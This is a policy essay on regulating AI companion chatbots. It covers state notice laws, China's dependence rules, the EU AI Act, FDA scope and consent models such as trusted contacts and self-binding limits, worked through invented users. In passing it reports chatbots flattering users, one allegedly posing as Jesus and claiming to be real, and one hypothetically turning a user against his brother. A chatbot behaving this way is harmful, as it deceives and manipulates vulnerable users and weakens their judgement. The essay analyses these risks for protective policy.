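New York acted first, in May 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companies to notify the user that they are "not communicating with a human". Companies must show this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. They must also try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention fund.

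New York's definition is narrower than California's. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI might rely on that exclusion, but a lonely person can become attached to a product sold as a work assistant. JCOTS concludes that it makes little sense for policy to separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

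By June 2026, 11 states had such laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often each law requires a reminder that the user is talking to AI.

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |
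| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |

Totals vary with what people count as a chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) also lists laws that New Hampshire, Utah and Maine passed in 2025.

Some of the newer laws require more than notices. Oregon will require companies to use clinical best practice to decide what further help a chatbot gives a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice that it is artificial. Washington's rule could matter to someone like Michael Lines, whose lawyers allege that ChatGPT wrote to him as Jesus and offered evidence that it was real. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

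Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California has since added limits on chatbot sessions as part of a package to protect children, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. Unlike a break reminder, a session limit doesn't depend on a teenager agreeing to stop.

If Ines's five daily conversations last 20 minutes each, she would spend about 608 hours a year with her companion without receiving a three-hour reminder. If the companion falls under each law and is obviously a chatbot, she would get these notices in a year.

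| State | Notices about AI | What they would tell her |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | Nothing, apart from the line about minors |
| Oregon | None | Nothing |
| New York | 365 | She is not talking to a human |
| Washington | 1,825, if each conversation counts as a new interaction | The chatbot is artificial and not human |

New York and Washington would require the chatbot to interrupt the user often, but only to tell her something she already knows. None of the four states would require the company to tell her that her conversations had moved later into the night or that the chatbot tends to take her side.

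### What a chatbot is and what it may do

None of the laws in California, New York, Oregon and Washington requires a notice that months of chatbot use may increase attachment or make people surer that they are right. A notice that a chatbot is artificial does not tell users about these possible effects. California's suitability notice comes closest, but it is about minors and doesn't mention effects over time. JCOTS's list of the provisions that most state proposals share does not include a notice about such effects either, although an individual state's proposal could.

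Legislators have good reasons to prefer the first kind of notice. It is true of every chatbot, and no trial is needed to prove it. A notice about cumulative effects would rest on much weaker evidence, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech, as they have challenged the social media labels. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. But a notice can accurately describe a narrower finding, such as the effect of a single flattering conversation on people's willingness to apologise.

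A bill in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, might help fill the gap in the evidence. It would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would also block states from passing laws on the same matters. The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and remind minors to take breaks after three hours. JCOTS reports that no federal chatbot bill had become law by August 2026.

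### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules address dependence more directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that Chinese policy discussions often cite the Character.AI case, and that an influential safety framework had already listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk. The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction.

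The first draft was stricter than the final text in some ways. The table compares the draft, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), with the final text, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| | Draft of December 2025 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting dependence | Assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and intervene in cases of addiction | Be able to warn of excessive dependence, and promptly identify risks to users' safety |
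| Notice to a user who seems dependent | A pop-up stating that the content comes from AI | A prominent notice stating the same |
| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up telling the user to pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Explicit signs of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
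| Flattery | No specific ban | A ban on catering to users so much that it causes dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships |

The aisafetychina newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final version of China's rules as easier on industry but stricter on child protection. Companies may no longer offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

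For adults, the ban on excessive catering is the most interesting change. It requires companies to design against something very close to sycophancy, and a notice on the screen would not satisfy it. The rules also forbid companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social life a goal of the service. To enforce the ban on excessive catering, a regulator would have to decide how much agreement is excessive and whether it had damaged a relationship. Ines's sister could describe the break between them, but it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused it.

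The notice for dependent users is much weaker. If a company discovers that Ines is becoming too dependent, it must remind her that the content comes from AI, but this clause doesn't require it to tell her that she seems dependent or why it thinks so. She wouldn't get the two-hour reminder, because her conversations are too short. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes that reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, but the translated text applies it to everyone who uses a service continuously.

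A company might also avoid discovering dependence by not looking for it, as the British gambling cases suggest. China requires companies to be able to warn of dependence and larger services to file safety assessments, which should make that harder. But more thorough monitoring would involve reading more of users' private conversations. The same rules ban content that violates "socialist core values", so users have reason to worry about what else a company might look for.

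The fines are modest. According to Latham & Watkins, serious violations in China carry fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if they harm someone's life or health. New York can seek $15,000 for each day of a violation. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat to a large firm.

Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots in response to the rules, according to Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). This may protect some people from dependence, but it also took the characters away from adults who enjoyed them. Removing a feature can be cheaper for a company than working out which users it harms.

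### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Like California's notice, this would probably not help Ines, because her app is plainly a chatbot.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act could do more to protect users. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, this includes harm that accumulates over time. A company can't avoid the ban by disclosing what it does.

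Steady flattery might meet this test if it led Ines to leave her job because of false beliefs about her manager. The company would reply that it had trained the chatbot to be pleasant, not to manipulate. That defence could matter because, although Article 5 covers effects as well as objectives, the technique must still be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. OpenAI could make the same defence of the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. The defence would be less convincing from a company that knew about the effect and kept the design because it increased use.

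A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. Someone with bipolar disorder might qualify because of disability. Loneliness is less certain to qualify, since the preamble's examples of vulnerable social situations are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Ines was well and under no pressure in January, so she would have trouble showing that this ban covers her, even if she had become vulnerable by September.

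### Why the FDA does not regulate most chatbots

In the United States, a company that wanted to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression would come under FDA regulation, because software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA can then demand evidence that the software works and control its labelling, somewhat as it does for drugs.

In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee, which can advise the agency but cannot make rules, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its main example was a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, but it also considered versions available without a prescription. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on low-risk "general wellness" products, which it generally does not regulate as devices. A product can still fall under that policy if its maker promises relaxation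 or a healthier lifestyle instead of treatment.

General chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules because their makers don't claim to treat anything. The terms Ines accepted stated that her chatbot does not replace professional care, which warns users but also helps the company show that its product is not a medical device. Even if she discusses her despair with it every night, her use alone would not normally establish what the maker intended. Advertising or other evidence of how the company expects people to use the product might.

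States can act where a chatbot claims medical credentials. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character called "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, JCOTS reports. Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health care. These measures cover false or unlicensed therapy, but not companion chatbots that never claim to be therapists.

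Julian De Freitas and Glenn Cohen (2025), in *Disclosure, Humanizing, and Contextual Vulnerability of Generative AI Chatbots*, argue that companies should have to disclose when their apps use generative chatbots. They say human-like chatbots lead people to use apps in ways the makers did not intend, which can create mental health risks. On this argument, the duty to disclose should depend on how people use a product as well as on its stated purpose.

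For a product like Ines's, that seems a better starting point than the FDA's definition. Disclosure would be most useful where a company adds a generative chatbot to an app people already trust, such as a sleep tracker, and users don't realise its answers are no longer scripted. But Ines already knew she was using a chatbot, so disclosure would help her only if it covered the risks of using it for months.

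### Do reminders help?

Supporters of New York's law accept that most users know they are talking to a machine. Assemblymember Alex Bores told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people who know a companion is an AI still "start to treat it like it is a human". He thinks a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for a chatbot. An interruption could work without teaching users anything, which answers the objection that the notices tell them nothing new.

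There is little evidence that reminding users they are talking to an AI protects them. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants knew that they were using a chatbot, but their sadness at the end of conversations still rose week after week. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought an AI had written a reply trusted it less but were just as easily swayed by its flattery. Neither team tested repeated reminders, which might do something that knowledge alone does not, but these results count against relying on reminders to protect people's judgement.

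Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. If an isolated person is in distress, hearing again that their only confidant is not a person might make them feel more alone. Someone deeply attached to a character might also grieve that they can never be together, which in the worst case could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

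They argue from related research, not a trial of reminders, so their article doesn't show how often this happens. Their argument is strongest against a fixed schedule, which might deliver the message just after someone has written that nobody else cares about them. A company could delay the reminder at that moment and offer a way to reach a person instead, but a law that requires a notice every three hours may not allow the delay. Supporters of reminders can fairly reply that some users do lose track of what they are talking to, as Mariah Hill may have done when she hoped to reach a dead loved one through ChatGPT.

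Break reminders raise a different problem, because an interruption can make people want to go back. In a gambling experiment, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues found that players who had to take a break from computer blackjack craved the game more than those who played on. The study measured cravings on only one occasion, and its findings may not apply to chatbots or to months of use. Still, it is a reason to measure what users do after a break as well as whether they take one.

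JCOTS recommends break reminders every two hours for all users, along with summaries of how much each person has used the chatbot. For Ines, a summary seems more promising than another statement that her companion is artificial. It could show that she had spent 50 hours talking to the companion that month, much as the better gambling messages showed players what they had lost. She might not have known this, but she still could not tell from it whether her judgement had changed.

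JCOTS admits that the available policies are untested but weighs this against the risk of doing nothing. It argues that legislators waited too long for evidence on social media, and it wants the data produced by a new law to be reviewed after one year. As with the social media labels, the review would be more informative if companies first showed reminders to randomly chosen users. Researchers could then separately study the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

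## Proposals for consent that is renewed, shared or given in advance

The chatbot laws rely mostly on standard notices, and JCOTS hopes that a year's data will show how to improve them. But two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that making one party give another a standard package of information "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". If they are right, people like Ines need something other than another message on the screen. Biobank researchers, psychiatrists, lawyers and chatbot companies have suggested alternatives.

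### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed other researchers' studies of whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules generally fail, partly because many steps have to succeed. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, the company has to present it clearly, and the user has to read it, understand it and act on it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all five succeed about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). If the product has weakened the user's judgement so much that the last step succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 8 per cent.

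They accept that information sometimes helps people decide, but they object to pre-packaged disclosure as a way of regulating, which they say can also drive out better rules. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their later book, they write that "if disclosure could work, it would be working now," since able people have already tried summaries, boxes, charts and spoken warnings.

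That seems too sweeping. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives counterexamples such as fuel economy labels, greenhouse gas reporting and the Energy Star label for efficient products. The essay doesn't measure how much good these did, and Energy Star is voluntary, so it is weak evidence about mandates. Fuel economy is the best example for chatbots, because it is a single number that buyers see while they are choosing and can compare between cars. A chatbot could carry a similar score for how often it sides with users who most people think are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues have already measured something close to this.

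Disclosure can also work when users ignore it. The essay argues that having to report information makes firms examine their own conduct, and that certified accounts help investors and regulators catch fraud. BBC journalists read the outdated frequencies in the leaflets for Parkinson's drugs, whether or not patients did, and the regulator agreed to correct them. If chatbot companies had to publish how many users' daily hours had risen tenfold, and how those users were doing, doctors would know what to ask patients about and researchers could check the companies' claims. But this would help future users more than someone already in difficulty.

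### Asking again as use grows

Marek, another invented user, starts using a chatbot on 1 January for twenty minutes a day, mostly to talk about cooking and football. His use grows by the same proportion every month and reaches five hours a day by 1 November. He may be in trouble, or he may be recovering from an operation and enjoying the company. In January he agreed to the effects of twenty minutes a day, whatever they might be, but nobody has asked him whether he accepts the effects of five hours.

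Medical researchers have a similar problem with biobanks, which store samples and health records for future studies that donors cannot foresee. Under dynamic consent, donors can review and change their permissions online, and the researchers keep them informed as the work develops. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in northern Italy that has worked this way since 2011.

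Of the 13,393 people who joined CHRIS by 2018, only 22 changed a choice during those years, or about one in 600. The median change came 18 days after the person first consented. Most people may have been content with their choices. More than 98 per cent had agreed to share their data, and participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their minds. Others may have forgotten that they could. Mascalzoni and colleagues did not formally evaluate the system's results, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. In either case, a settings page that users must decide to open would do little for someone who is losing insight, so the company would have to ask users whether they still consent.

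How often it asks makes a large difference to Marek.

| When the company asks again | Dates | His daily use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 January | Probably five hours or more |
| Each time his use doubles | Mid-March, early June, late August | 40 minutes, 80 minutes, 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Every day | 304 times by 1 November | From 20 minutes to five hours |

Daily requests would soon become meaningless. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns of "consent fatigue" and argues that consent loses what makes it valid once it becomes routine. It also raises the question of how different a new use must be before researchers have to ask again, and who decides. Doubling is an arbitrary but clear threshold. It would need a minimum, so that going from one minute to two does not trigger a new request.

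The company could also ask again when the evidence or the product changes. In 2018, the CHRIS team began planning studies that would call back people with particular genes. The team asked participants which of their results they would want to know, then revised the consent form to offer choices about four types of result. OpenAI could have asked users a similar question before the GPT-4o update, if it had known what the update would do.

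These proposals obtain consent only if not answering has a consequence. If Marek can swipe the question away and carry on, he has only been notified. A stricter version would return his daily allowance to the level he last agreed to until he replied. CHRIS is a useful model for the question itself, because when someone answers no to an essential item, a member of staff explains why it is needed. This gives both of them a chance to discover a misunderstanding.

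Marek's answer would be most reliable in March, when asking would also seem least necessary because hardly anyone worries about 40 minutes a day.

### Telling people that they may become different

A fuller conversation at the start might prepare Marek for those later questions. In *Ethics and ego dissolution*, Smith and Sisti (2021) propose one for treatment with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. A psychiatrist can explain the side effects of an ordinary antidepressant in a few minutes, but psilocybin can also change a patient's values and personality, and some of those changes may be unwelcome. For example, an atheist might come to believe in God and fall out with people close to them.

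Smith and Sisti suggest that doctors tell patients that they may become more spiritual, whatever they believe now, and that their families may see them as different. The doctor would then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" This question is the best part of the proposal because it makes patients compare the possible change with what they care about. Smith and Sisti worry that an atheist will accept that other people have religious experiences on the drug but assume that they would never take their own seriously. In January, Marek could easily make the same mistake about becoming attached to a chatbot.

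Psychedelic researchers already hold preparatory sessions where they discuss the range of possible experiences, and Smith and Sisti want these sessions to count as part of consent. They knew of no detailed review of what happens in the sessions, and they did not test whether their consent wording improves understanding.

One objection is that ordinary antidepressants change personality too. Smith and Sisti reply that psilocybin has larger effects on extraversion and openness to experience. Later evidence makes this less clear for openness. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to psilocybin therapy or escitalopram, a common antidepressant. After six weeks, openness had risen by 0.23 in the psilocybin group and 0.28 in the escitalopram group. Neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, fell by 0.63 with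 psilocybin and 0.38 with escitalopram.

Their other reply is that psilocybin may change someone in an afternoon, whereas a patient on a daily pill can notice its effects and stop. By that reasoning, Marek needs less warning because he has ten months to reconsider, but this assumes that his judgement stays sound during that time.

Warnings may describe changes that never happen. Smith and Sisti themselves recall that ethicists once feared for the identity of people who received face transplants, and that those fears came to look like speculation. A chatbot company might tell Marek that some heavy users may come to rely on the chatbot to settle their doubts and see less of their friends. It could add that nobody knows how often this happens and that his friends might notice before he does, then ask which changes he would mind.

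If he writes that he would hate to give up playing football on Thursdays, the company could show him that sentence in August. By then he might be a poor judge of whether he had changed, but he would know whether he had played last Thursday.

### Binding a later self

Marek could go further and decide in January what should happen in August. Some people with bipolar disorder want to make this kind of arrangement with their doctors. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person who is well asks for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. In Homer, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a person cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances it was written for, unlike an ordinary psychiatric advance directive.

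Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who gave usable reasons for their views, 82 per cent supported self-binding directives, 12 per cent rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Nearly nine in ten supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. The response rate was under 6 per cent, and the question opened with the statement that some people think the directives are a good idea, so support among all patients could be considerably lower.

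People who support the directives in a survey also might not use them. Dutch law has provided for the directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people have completed one and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

The more basic objection is that the later self may be right. In the British survey, 40 per cent of those who rejected the idea said that their thinking when unwell is still valid. One respondent described being happy and productive while manic, and making important progress in life. The respondent had lived through both states, unlike the psychiatrists who might call this a lack of insight. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* adds that advocates usually want these contracts enforced while the patient is probably still legally competent. Doctors would then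 be overruling a competent adult because of an earlier decision that the adult no longer agrees with.

The case for binding is weaker for Marek than for most of the people in the survey. Many of them knew from experience what a severe episode was like. They mostly described a definite shift from clear to unclear thinking, which gives doctors a point at which to act. Marek has no earlier episode to learn from, his use rises by a few minutes a week, and no clinician is there to assess him. Someone like Michael Lines, who has recovered and can reread his chat logs, would be much better placed to write instructions for next time.

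A milder version would suit Marek better. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", tools that let people set a limit on their use of an app and then enforce it, such as a browser extension that locks them out of Facebook after 30 minutes. They resemble gambling self-exclusion but usually involve much smaller sacrifices. In January, Marek could set a limit of 90 minutes a day and have any increase take effect only after a week. His daily use would reach the limit in mid-June. If he had just had his operation and wanted more time for company, he would have to wait a week for it.

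With the delay, Marek can still override the limit later if he keeps asking. That is a reasonable concession, because he may by then know something he didn't know in January. The limit therefore guards against an impulsive request on a bad night but not a settled change of mind, and he could always open a different chatbot.

### Naming someone who will be told

Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name another adult for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be at risk. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user invites one person, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they are also concerned, OpenAI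 sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm has come up, without a transcript.

The user makes this decision in advance, as some people who have been suicidal say they want to. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026) that members of its support groups had asked for a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, was less sure that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to sign up, because such people often believe they are a burden to others.

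People also have to know that the feature exists. NPR's reporter and her editor both used ChatGPT but had never learned of it from the app. A colleague who opened a new account in September didn't either. When she asked the chatbot about the feature in voice mode, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

For teenagers, companies have mostly chosen the parent as the contact. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their child discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta's chatbot. Staff review each case first, but the parent gets an alert even if the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to call emergency services for users of any age who seem to be in immediate danger. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss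 self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be preparing parental alerts for its Gemini chatbot.

All these alerts are about self-harm or suicide. If Marek had named his brother as a contact in January, his brother would have received no alert as Marek's use grew from 20 minutes to five hours a day, because Marek never mentioned hurting himself. A company could let users choose other triggers. Marek might ask it to tell his brother if he averaged more than three hours a day for a month, and that alert would go out in early October. The message would only need to give his average, so nobody would have to read his conversations or guess at his state of mind. His brother could then judge whether something was wrong, as the wife of the man on pramipexole did. Most such alerts would probably concern people who are fine, but a false alarm would only lead to a phone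 call from a brother.

Meta's policy of alerting parents in doubtful cases is sensible for most families but dangerous for some teenagers. A teenager may be thinking of self-harm because of what a parent does to her, and an alert that she has been talking about self-harm would then go to that parent. Reviewers could look for signs of fear or violence at home before they send an alert, though they will miss some. For these teenagers, a school counsellor or a helpline would be a safer contact.

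Adults can choose their own contact, but a controlling partner can insist on being chosen. One person in the bipolar survey rejected binding directives partly because "my family are very controlling". OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, which helps someone who is being coerced. The same rule also lets Marek remove his brother in September, after the chatbot has told him for weeks that his brother has never understood him. Stein-Erik Soelberg is unlikely to have kept his mother as a contact once he suspected her of plotting against him. The company could delay removal or notify the contact, but either step could expose a frightened user to the person she is trying to escape. Immediate, silent removal seems the better default, even though it will sometimes fail people like Marek.

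### Duties that do not depend on consent

Each of these arrangements requires Marek to do something in January, when he has no particular reason to. Some legal scholars would put the obligation on the company instead. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argues that the law should treat some online businesses as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has to put a client's interests ahead of its own. Balkin reasons that users, like clients, reveal a great deal about themselves to companies that know much more than they do, and that users have no practical way to check how those companies use the information.

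Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed this into a duty of loyalty. Under it, companies could not use people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with the best interests of users who trust them, even if those users had clicked to agree. A chatbot company with this duty could no longer tell Ines or Marek that it deals with its users at arm's length.

Other proposals start from personal relationships. In *The Law of Attachment* (Columbia University), the law professor Clare Huntington proposes adapting family law's ideas of vulnerability and care to AI companions, because using them can feel like therapy but comes without its safeguards. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) suggests that companies whose chatbots interact emotionally with children should owe those children the same duty of care as a human caregiver. The analogy works better for children than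 for adults, because caregivers decide when a child should stop an activity, and few adults want a software company to decide that for them.

The main objection to all such duties is that the company has to judge what Marek's best interests are in order to act in them. It might decide that five hours a day is bad for him when those hours are the best part of his week. Another company might claim to be acting loyally while steering users away from an unpopular religion, or towards reconciling with relatives they had good reason to leave.

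A narrower duty avoids much of this. The law could forbid a company from exploiting users without requiring it to improve them. The company could not train the chatbot to plead when Marek says goodnight, or keep a flattering version because people stay longer, whatever it thought of how he spends his evenings. A design duty could go a little further and require the company to test for sycophancy and reduce it for everyone. The company would still be deciding what is good for users, but it already does that whenever it chooses which answers to reward in training.

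Even the narrow version depends on separating the company's interests from the user's. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business that profits from users' attention cannot serve both. Legislators can override the shareholders' claim by making disloyalty to users illegal, but enforcing that law would be harder. If the company whose product Marek uses sells advertising, it gains from his fifth hour of use, and a regulator would know to look for attempts to prolong his use. If he pays a flat monthly fee, the company probably loses money on that hour. It could then cut him off after two hours and say this was for his own good, and that claim would be very hard to disprove.
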